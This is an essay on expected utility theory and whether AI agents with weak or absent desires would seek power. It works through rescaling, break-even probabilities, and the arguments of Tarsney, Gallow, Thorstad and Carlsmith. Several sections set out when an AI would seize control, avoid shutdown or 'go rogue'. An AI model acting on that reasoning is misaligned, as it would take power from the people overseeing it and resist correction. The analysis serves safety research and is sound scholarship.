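# Desirelessness and weak preferences in agents that maximize expected utility

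## What a utility function records and what rescaling leaves unchanged

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) by how probable the agent takes each action's possible results to be and by a utility function, which gives every result a number. An agent that fits the theory prefers the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with human choices in mind, but some writers now use it to ask how an advanced AI system would behave, and in particular whether it would try to gain power.

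Power here means the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. The usual reason to expect agents to seek power is that it helps with nearly any goal they might have. This idea is called instrumental convergence. People sometimes reply that it holds only for agents with strong desires, and that an agent with mild desires would leave power alone. For example, someone who cares intensely about a cause may spend decades working toward high office, while someone who would mildly like a few more benches in the local park will not.

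In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow's own ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the wealth and the attempt could fail. If an agent's desire is mild, trying seems even less likely to be worthwhile. But Gallow also remarks that a cost is simply something an agent does not want. If all of an agent's wants are mild, its wish to avoid the costs is mild too, and it is no longer obvious whether trying is worthwhile.

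Carlsmith writes, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that an AI need only care "at least a little" about promoting some outcome for power to be useful to it. Whether it then seeks power depends on its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is. The AI uses the same set of wants to evaluate all of these except its chance of success.

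Utility has no natural unit, so the size of an agent's utilities can't tell us whether its preferences are strong or mild. If we multiply all of the utilities by a thousand, or by a thousandth, the new numbers describe exactly the same agent.

A related proposal, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, avoids this difficulty. It concerns preferences that developers can satisfy by giving up little, such as an AI's desire for a high score from a grader, however strongly the AI holds them.

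### Outcomes, gambles and preferences

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described fully enough to include whatever the agent cares about. A gamble (decision theorists usually write "lottery") is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A preference is a comparison between two outcomes or gambles, in which the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

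Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others argued that choices reveal only an ordering. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. An ordering alone is not enough to compare gambles by their average utility, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3. Another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks above the first.

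Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to assign utilities that record more than the order of an agent's preferences, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They used choices between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble on the other two, and adjust the chances until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

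The method also assigns utilities to outcomes outside the range between the two starting points. If the traveller is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Amsterdam or some fourth city, then the fourth city has utility 2, because an even chance of 0 (Amsterdam) or 2 has an expected utility of 1, the same as Cardiff.

The quantity at work is expected utility. For a gamble *L* that gives outcome *O*₁ with probability *p*₁, outcome *O*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on,

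EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + …

Nothing so far guarantees that an agent ranks gambles this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when it does. They listed conditions on preferences, which decision theorists call axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
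- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects these conditions to numbers. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. (The proof also assumes that an agent treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equal to the simple gamble with the same final chances.)

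People do not always satisfy the axioms. Some say they would not risk any chance of death, however small, for $10. This conflicts with continuity, though the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced a counterexample to independence in the 1950s that is harder to dismiss. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. No utility function over the amounts of money reproduces both choices.

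The axioms constrain how an agent's comparisons fit together, but not how strongly the agent feels about anything, so an agent with only mild desires can satisfy them as well as a zealot can. The utilities come afterwards, as a record of the comparisons. Arbital's *Utility function* warns against the common mistake of thinking that an agent pursues chocolate ice cream to obtain some further thing called utility. The utility of ice cream measures how strongly the agent pursues ice cream relative to the other things it pursues.

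### Multiplying and adding

Rescaling a utility function, or applying a positive affine transformation, means multiplying it by a positive constant, adding a constant, or both. The table shows two rescalings of the traveller's utilities and adds two gambles, one slightly worse than Bangkok and one slightly better.

| Option | *u* | 0.001*u* | 4*u* + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 1 |
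| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.00075 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 70% Cardiff, 30% Amsterdam | 0.70 | 0.00070 | 3.8 |
| 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.80 | 0.00080 | 4.2 |

In every column, the traveller chooses Bangkok over the 70% gamble but takes the 80% gamble over Bangkok. The columns all describe the same traveller, who would run the same risks for a trip to Cardiff, even though the middle column makes them look as if they barely care where they go.

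In general, replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, changes a gamble's expected utility from EU to *a*EU + *b*, because the gamble's probabilities add up to one. The difference in expected utility between any two gambles is therefore multiplied by *a*. Since *a* is positive, whichever gamble had the higher expected utility still does.

An agent makes the same choices when all its utilities are multiplied by the same positive number *a*, even if *a* is one billionth. Contrary to intuition, the agent does not gradually become more passive as *a* shrinks. Its preferences disappear all at once at *a* = 0, where every outcome has the same utility. In expected utility theory, shrinking the whole function therefore cannot produce an agent partway between the original and a completely indifferent one.

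Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome also leaves preferences unchanged, but adding it to only some outcomes can make them appear to reverse. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) gives an example. Vanilla ice cream has utility 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate seems to be worth 4, which is better than vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both raises vanilla to 7 and chocolate to 12, and the gamble now seems to be worth 6, which is worse than vanilla. As commenters pointed out, this leaves out a third outcome, in which the agent loses the gamble and gets no ice cream. Liron's first calculation implicitly used a utility of 0 for that outcome, so it must also rise to 4. The gamble is then worth half of 12 plus half of 4, which is 8, and it beats vanilla by 1, as it did before.

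When thinking about mild desires, it is easy to shrink the utility of a goal and forget to shrink the disutility of the effort it takes. Suppose an agent assigns 8 to ice cream, −1 to the walk to the shop, and 0 to staying at home, and that the values of the ice cream and the walk simply add up. The trip is worth 7, so the agent goes. Dividing every utility by a thousand makes the trip worth 0.007, which is still more than 0, so the agent still goes. Dividing only the utility of the ice cream by a thousand makes the trip worth 0.008 − 1, which is less than 0, so the agent stays at home. The picture of the mild agent that cannot be bothered seems to come from this last calculation. Such an agent is possible, but it would make different trade-offs from the first agent, so its utility function is not a rescaling of the first agent's.

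### Ratios of differences

Like utility scales, the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ in both their zero and their unit. Twenty degrees is twice ten degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales. Comparisons of differences are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example that 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C. Both gaps are 3.6 degrees in Fahrenheit, so they are still equal.

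Measurement theorists call a scale of this kind an interval scale. Utility is measured on one, as is temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and both the unit and the zero are matters of convention. With length, only the unit is a matter of convention, so an arm four times as long as a pencil is four times as long in any unit. The forum post *terminology suggestion say degrees utility instead of utils* proposes renaming the unit of utility to remind people that utility is like temperature in this way.

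So a single utility means nothing alone, and neither does a single difference between two utilities. It takes three outcomes to get something that survives. One commenter on the ice cream puzzle recommends dividing one difference by another:

[*u*(chocolate) − *u*(nothing)] / [*u*(vanilla) − *u*(nothing)] = (8 − 0)/(3 − 0) ≈ 2.67

Adding 4 to all three utilities makes the ratio (12 − 4)/(7 − 4), which is still 2.67. Multiplying all three by 0.001 doesn't change the ratio either. In this agent's choices, going from no ice cream to chocolate counts for 2.67 times as much as going from none to vanilla.

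These ratios correspond to probabilities at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome. The inverse of the ice cream ratio, 3/8, is the chance of chocolate (with nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as vanilla for certain. The traveller's 3/4 is the same kind of number. For a bid for power, it is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which the agent prefers the bid to the status quo. Weakening an agent's desires can make it less interested in power only by changing a ratio of this kind or something outside the utility function.

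No ratio of utility differences captures how much the options matter to the agent in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who have the same preferences over every option, gambles included. One sees the options as ranging from torture to excellence, while the other has a negative disposition and finds none of them all that great. Without further assumptions, the same utility function fits both equally well. Philosophers also dispute whether the differences within one person's utility function measure how intensely that person wants things, or only which risks the person would take.

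### Two meanings of "weak preference"

In decision theory, an agent weakly prefers A to B when it considers A at least as good as B, meaning that it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent between the two. Weak preference is like "greater than or equal to" in arithmetic, and strict preference is like "greater than". The word "weak" does not refer to strength of feeling, so a parent who would die to save a child weakly prefers that the child live, and a completely indifferent agent weakly prefers every outcome to every other.

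A preference that is weak in the everyday sense has low intensity, but it can still be strict. An agent that maximizes expected utility will always choose A over B if A has even slightly higher utility and nothing else is at stake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with a just noticeable difference, in which an agent prefers A to B only if A's utility exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. If the agent's utilities are divided by a thousand and the threshold stays the same, many of its preferences vanish. The size of the utilities matters in this model because the threshold provides a unit for measuring them. But indifference in the model need not be transitive. For example, a coffee drinker might be offered a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring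 cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not apply to this drinker because transitivity is one of its axioms.

An agent that "lacks strong desires" might therefore be any of several quite different agents:

- It may be completely indifferent, with the same utility for every outcome.
- It may have a goal of low relative weight, one that counts for little against its other goals inside a single utility function.
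- It may want things less intensely than some other agent does, if there is a scale that covers both.
- Its utility differences may be small next to its choice noise (randomness in choice that shrinks as the utility difference between options grows) or next to the pull of a default policy, the behaviour it stays close to unless reward draws it away.
- Its utility function may be flat, with small differences across some range of outcomes compared with the differences elsewhere in the same function.
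- It may have equanimity, the steadiness of mind toward gain and loss that Buddhist, Hindu and Stoic texts teach.

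## How much an agent gains from acquiring power

### The break-even probability

An agent considering a bid for power has three results to compare: the bid succeeds, the bid fails, or the agent never tries and keeps the status quo. If the bid succeeds with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* × *u*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(failure). The agent prefers to bid when this is greater than *u*(status quo). Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

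*p*∗ = [*u*(status quo) − *u*(failure)] / [*u*(success) − *u*(failure)]

Suppose failure has utility 0, the status quo 6 and success 10. Then *p*∗ is 6/10, so the agent bids for power if its chance of success is above 60% and otherwise keeps the status quo. The table shows the calculation for a bid with a 70% chance of success, both with these utilities and with all three multiplied by 0.001.

| | *u* | 0.001*u* |
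|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo | 6 | 0.006 |
| Success | 10 | 0.010 |
| Expected utility of a 70% bid | 7 | 0.007 |
| Expected gain from bidding | 1 | 0.001 |
| Break-even probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent bids in both columns, even when its expected gain is only 0.001. The loss from failing shrinks as well, from 6 to 0.006, and the gain is one sixth of that loss each time.

Equivalently, the agent bids when its odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than its loss from failing divided by its gain from succeeding. Here it would lose 6 or gain 4, so it needs odds better than 6 to 4.

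Some agents are much harder to tempt. If the status quo had utility 9, because the agent was nearly as content without power as with it, *p*∗ would be 0.9. It would also be 36/40, or 0.9, if the status quo stayed at 6 and failure had utility −30. Neither agent is a rescaling of the original. The second agent stays away from power because it strongly wants to avoid failure, which is different from the mild desires that people hope will make an agent safe.

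### The cost of trying

A bid for power usually costs something even when it works. If the costs take *c* off the agent's utility whether or not the bid succeeds, *c* joins the top of the fraction:

*p*∗ = [*u*(status quo) + *c* − *u*(failure)] / [*u*(success) − *u*(failure)]

With *c* = 1, the agent in the table needs a 70% chance instead of 60%. Multiplying everything by 0.001, including *c*, gives 0.007/0.010, which is still 0.7. If we repeat the mistake from the ice cream example and shrink everything except *c*, we get 1.006/0.010, or 100.6, and the agent never bids.

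The mistake is easy to make because the time and resources a plan uses are often measured in physical units. A plan's length in months doesn't depend on the agent's utilities, but those months count against the plan only to the extent that the agent would rather spend them on something else.

A recent formal model shows the same thing. Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward *r* at every time-step until humans shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability *s* at each step. The AI can instead pay a one-off cost *C* to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. It values reward one step later at a fraction *γ* of reward now, so a *γ* near 1 means that it is patient. Taking control is worth it when

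*C* < *r* × [*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))]

For an AI with *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the bracket comes to 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 time-steps' worth of reward to take control. An AI with *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown would give up fewer than four. Patience matters a great deal in this model. The size of the reward doesn't matter if *C* shrinks in proportion, because the threshold is a number of time-steps.

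Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will take control unless strong alignment or outside institutions prevent it. But Saklakov assumes that the attempt never fails, so the model leaves out the risk of failure, which the break-even probability measures.

### Why more power is worth something to almost any agent

So far we have assumed that the agent prefers success to the status quo. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) asks when we can expect this of an agent whose goals we don't know.

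Tarsney uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. From any position in a tree, the agent's later choices determine which gamble over the outcomes it faces. A position gives more power if the set of gambles available from it is wider. Tarsney offers four ways to make "wider" precise and asks, for each one, how a randomly generated agent would choose between two positions, A and B.

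| Relation | A gives more power than B if | What the random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every gamble that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | Every gamble that B offers lies strictly inside A's set | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
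| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

The random agent maximizes expected utility and chooses at random when options tie. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over any other and gives every region of possible utility functions a positive probability. But the distribution gives probability zero to uniform functions, which assign every outcome the same utility.

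The easiest case is when the options in situation A include all the options in situation B. A is then never worse for the agent, because it could do in A whatever it would do in B. A may be no better, since extra options don't help an agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain. Tarsney applies this reasoning to survival, since a destroyed agent has only one gamble left, and a surviving agent could produce roughly the same gamble by doing nothing. Similar reasoning applies to free information, because the agent can always ignore it.

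Interiority requires A to widen the agent's options in every direction. Suppose B gives equal chances of three outcomes with utilities 0, 6 and 10, so its expected utility is 5.33. A lets the agent start from the same gamble and move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The agent moves ten points from the worst outcome to the best, which raises its expected utility by 0.1 × 10 = 1, to 6.33.

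Tarsney's proof generalizes this step. The best gamble available in B lies strictly inside A's set, so A lets the agent move some small probability *ε* from a worse outcome to a better one. This raises expected utility by *ε* × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)], which is greater than zero. The argument fails only if the utility function is uniform, meaning that no outcome is better than another.

The proof holds at every scale because it requires only that two utilities differ by some amount, however small. Multiplying the utility function by 0.001 makes the gain numerically a thousand times smaller, but not zero. Tarsney begins by rescaling all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves every choice the same.

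Agents will also take risks for this kind of power. Suppose the agent in the example can stay in B or try to reach A, and failing means the worst outcome for certain. It is indifferent between the two when the probability of success is 5.33/6.33, or about 84%, so it would accept up to about a 16% risk of failure. It would accept the same risk if all its utilities were a thousandth as large. Tarsney shows that every agent with a non-uniform utility function will accept some risk to reach a position that is more powerful in the interiority sense. The size of that risk depends on the agent's utilities and could be very small.

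### The limits of predicting power-seeking

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also considers relations that ignore which particular outcomes an agent can reach. These relations support weaker predictions. For example, a free choice between two outcomes gives more power, in the sense of permuted inclusion, than a coin flip between two others, but an agent that prefers both of the others to either of the first two will take the coin flip.

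Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An "easy to please" agent, which gives one outcome utility 0 and the rest utility 1, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and about 0.92 in the second. A "hard to please" agent, which gives one outcome utility 1 and the rest utility 0, has about 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The two agents want different kinds of power, so without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose.

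An agent that is easy to please still wants power to protect itself against the outcome it dislikes, even though its desires seem mild.

These difficulties mostly disappear when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent that maximizes expected utility prefers any other position to that one. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. The theorems are much less informative about how AI systems will behave if those systems exist among many competing powers, as people do now.

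Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses similar tools and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the distinction between power being useful to have and power being rational to pursue.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires. How much Sia wants each possible world is independent of how much it wants any other, and the distribution for each world is symmetric around the same average. In any one-off decision, Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. Gallow proves this by first subtracting the average from all of Sia's utilities, which is a rescaling and so changes no preferences. Each utility is now as likely to be a given amount above zero as the same amount below it, so the difference between the two acts' expected utilities is equally likely to be positive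 or negative.

This seems to conflict with Tarsney's result about interiority because the two philosophers describe outcomes differently. Gallow's worlds include the act Sia chose, so getting a paperclip after seizing power is a different world from getting one without seizing power, and Sia may prefer one to the other. On that description, no act offers every outcome that another offers, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh its usefulness, but thinks that an aversion is no more likely than an attraction if we know nothing about the agent's preferences.

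Gallow does find some biases. With three or more options, and desires drawn from a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. These acts have a wider spread of possible expected utilities, so they are more likely to have the highest expected utility (and also the lowest). The spread is *σ* × ‖*P*‖, where *σ* is the standard deviation of Sia's desire for each world and ‖*P*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to the worlds. An act that leads to one world for certain has ‖*P*‖ = 1, while an act that makes three worlds equally likely has ‖*P*‖ ≈ 0.58.

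According to the formula, if we make all of Sia's possible desires a thousand times weaker, *σ* and the spread for every act also fall by a factor of a thousand. Each act is still as likely to be the best as before.

Sia also tends to keep its current desires and to choose acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of many later ones. Today's prize is unlikely to be better than all the others, so Sia will probably wait. Gallow points out that this bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. If each round of Russian roulette that Sia survives brings another choice, while playing safe ends the game, the bias favours playing.

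### From wanting power to seeking it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if having power would help with a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and still less that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but he would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because robbery harms other people and he respects fairness and the law. In terms of the break-even formula, a successful robbery would be worse than the status quo once we count what it involves, so no probability of success is high enough to justify an attempt.

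An AI willing to disempower humanity would have to either care far too little about the harm, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or value some other goal enough to outweigh the harm, which he calls rapid swamping. Both depend on how the AI's utilities compare with one another, so an AI with only mild desires could have either problem.

Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that maximize reward. Roughly, it says that for most reward functions, keeping more options open is at least as good as closing them off, so avoiding shutdown tends to be the best policy. "Most" here means most ways of reshuffling the same rewards among different states. Thorstad makes three objections:

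- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and it takes a further argument to get from there to disempowering humanity.
- We could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sophisticated AI would instead treat Dreamland much like being shut down, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
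- An agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not merely lucky that the two values didn't come out the other way round.

Thorstad also objected in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers of AI systems, who will choose goals with some care.

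Tarsney's result about interiority is the best reply to the objections about Dreamland and reshuffling. It doesn't rely on counting reshuffled utility functions, because it applies to every non-uniform utility function, including the agent's actual one. Dreamland doesn't give the agent more power in this sense, since it offers relabelled copies of the agent's other options, not the options themselves. The objection about disempowering humanity still stands, and Tarsney doesn't claim to have answered it. In one of Tarsney's own examples, a group of friends order a pizza, and each would accept any topping that another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without anyone else losing power.

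Carlsmith sets out what else has to be true before an AI seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, or "goes rogue". It has to plan, act on its plans, stick to them, and consider plans that involve going rogue. It has to care about some result in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. And going rogue has to be better, by its own lights, than its best alternative. Carlsmith divides this last condition into factors that fit the break-even formula closely:

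- "Non-rogue satisfaction" is the utility of the status quo.
- "Ambition" is how much the AI values the power it would get.
- "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, which comes off the utility of success.
- "Failure aversion" reflects how low the utility of failure is.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, and live abroad under a false name. At those odds, she goes ahead only if success would improve her life more than failure would worsen it. Weakening all her motivations by the same factor would not protect the company, because she would want the money less but would also be less reluctant to steal and less afraid of prison.

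According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments about AI takeover assume a system so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly affects its choice, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. It only has to like the result slightly better than its best alternative. For example, if failure has a utility of 0, the status quo has a utility of 6 and the chance of success is 99.9%, a success with a utility of 6.01 is enough. Mild desires are therefore least reassuring in this situation.

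When takeover is harder, whether an agent gains from it depends much more on what the agent wants and what takeover would involve. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that someone might happily accept a flourishing kingdom but not want one they could win only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. The essay also imagines a person who wants to spend the coming week with their family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but they would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. They would probably stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Caring a thousand times less about both would not change that choice, but caring a thousand times less about only their family might.

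## Agents that are indifferent to every outcome

A completely indifferent agent has a constant utility function, which Tarsney calls uniform. Every outcome *O* has the same utility, *u*(*O*) = *k*. Rescaling utility to *au* + *b*, with *a* > 0, gives every outcome the utility *ak* + *b*, so the agent is indifferent on any scale. Nonzero utility differences change with the unit, but a difference of 0 stays at 0.

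If an agent assigns the same utility *k* to every outcome, every gamble also has an expected utility of *k*, because the probabilities add up to one. The agent is therefore indifferent to power and to everything else, including its own survival, other people's survival and doing as it is told. The formula for the break-even probability gives 0/0, because the numerator and denominator are both *k* − *k*. There is no single break-even point, because the agent is indifferent between bidding for power and not bidding, whatever the chance of success and whatever the downsides of bidding.

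Philosophers know this agent as the Zen monk. In an example from Eriksson and Hájek, a monk gazes across a valley, believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, and is indifferent among all things. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, uses the example to ask whether we can read people's beliefs off their preferences. The usual method looks at how much someone values a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise:

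*P*(claim) = [*u*(bet) − *u*($0)] / [*u*($1) − *u*($0)]

For the monk, who is indifferent to every outcome, this ratio is again 0/0, which is undefined. Elliott imagines two such monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs but the same preferences. A superintelligent indifferent agent and a very unintelligent one would also have the same preferences, so intelligence makes no difference to what such an agent gains from power.

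Elliott is inclined to think that the monk really could be indifferent to every outcome, though one might object that even the monk would prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott points out that decision theorists usually rule out such agents by assumption. Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey each built their theories on conditions that require the agent to prefer at least one thing to another.

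### Breaking ties

Every action is optimal for a completely indifferent agent, so expected utility theory allows it to do anything. Its behavior depends on how it breaks ties.

An agent that is indifferent to every outcome may choose at random, as Tarsney's random agent does when options tie. If three of its ten options lead to power, it has a 30% chance of ending up with power it doesn't want. If one option in a hundred leads irreversibly to power, and the agent faces a hundred such choices, its chance of ending up with power is about 63%.

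An indifferent agent that chooses at random at each step is unlikely to complete a long and difficult bid for power. If the bid takes ten steps, and only one option in ten continues it at each step, the agent has a one in ten billion chance of finishing. The chance could be much higher if the agent picked a complete plan at random and then carried it out, but a constant utility function gives it no reason to stick to a plan.

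The forum post *Agents that don't become maximisers* argues that if an expected utility maximizer finds it acceptable to choose at random among all its actions, it must find every one of those actions acceptable. The expected utility of choosing at random is an average of the actions' expected utilities, and an average equals the highest value only if all the values are the same. So a maximizer that doesn't mind acting at random doesn't mind seizing power either, if that is among its options.

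A constant utility function gives an agent no more reason to stay idle than to do anything else, although people often picture an agent without desires as idle. A rule of doing nothing has to come from somewhere else, such as the program that turns utilities into actions. If designers try to put the rule in the utility function by assigning 1 to outcomes in which the agent stays idle and 0 to all others, the function is no longer constant. The agent then has a goal, and it may have a reason to stop anyone who would put it to work later.

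Some tie-breaking rules amount to a second utility function, which the agent consults only when the first one gives a tie. Theorists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their second letters only when the first letters match. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, since no gain on the second function can make up for even a tiny loss on the first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses them to model a robot that is useful but still shuts down on instruction. If the first function is constant, the second decides every choice. The agent therefore still has desires, and it will want power whenever power helps bring about outcomes that the second function ranks highly.

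### The jump from zero to a tiny preference

Suppose we start with a completely indifferent agent and give it a very slight liking for park benches. Its utility function is now

*u* = *k* + *ε* × (number of benches)

where *ε* is a tiny positive number, say a trillionth. This is a rescaling of the number of benches, so the agent makes exactly the same choices as one whose utility simply is the number of benches. It will pick any action that raises the expected number of benches, whatever else that action does. If taking over a city would produce one more bench on average than leaving it alone, the agent prefers to take over the city.

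The person who mildly wants a few more benches behaves differently because they also want sleep, friends and a quiet life, and they want these more. The agent wants only benches. Shrinking *ε* further just rescales its utility function again, so the agent stays equally single-minded until *ε* reaches zero. If *ε* drops below zero, the agent becomes just as single-minded about destroying benches.

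Making an agent safe by removing its desires is difficult, because the agent is indifferent to every outcome only if its utility function is exactly constant. If a designer aims for a constant function and misses by a trillionth, the agent will pursue whichever outcomes the error gives higher utility. Any goal an agent could have can be represented by a utility function that close to constant.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that shows the same jump. It compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one based on the assumption that the system chooses completely at random, and the other on the assumption that it pursues a given utility function with whatever level of competence best fits its behaviour. The more the second prediction improves on the first, the more goal-directed the system is toward that utility function.

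In one example, a mouse can go left or right and knows which side the cheese is on. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and a prediction of 50% for each side scores −0.69, a difference of 0.19. The table also shows the effect of multiplying the utility of the cheese.

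| How the mouse behaves | Utility × 1 | Utility × 0.001 | Utility × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero leaves the measure unchanged. The zeros in the last column follow from their definition, because a constant function gives no reason to expect one action over another. (A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69 in the first two columns. The measure ignores whether a system maximizes or minimizes.)

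In ethics, a small probability that something matters can play the same role as a tiny preference. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that we must not base our actions on theories on which no action is better or worse than any other, however probable those theories are. Suppose someone is 99% sure that nothing matters and gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which helping a stranger is better than walking past. If "nothing matters" means that both options have equal value, the 99% adds the same amount to the expected value of each, and the 1% settles the choice. If it means that neither option has a value we could compare, their expected values can't be calculated.

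### Real maximizers near a tie

The ideal maximizer described so far responds to any difference in expected utility, however small, but no physical system does this perfectly. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) uses the old story of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the donkey stays put if it starts at either bale. If we gradually move its starting point from the left bale to the right, its position an hour later must also move from left to right without jumping, because physical systems respond continuously. Some starting points therefore leave it between the bales after an hour. The same is true for any length of time, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

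A real agent whose options are very nearly tied may hesitate where an ideal one would act. A default rule doesn't solve this problem, because a donkey that goes left whenever it can't decide still has to decide whether it can decide. Noise doesn't solve it either, since a random nudge is as likely to push the donkey into an undecided position as out of one.

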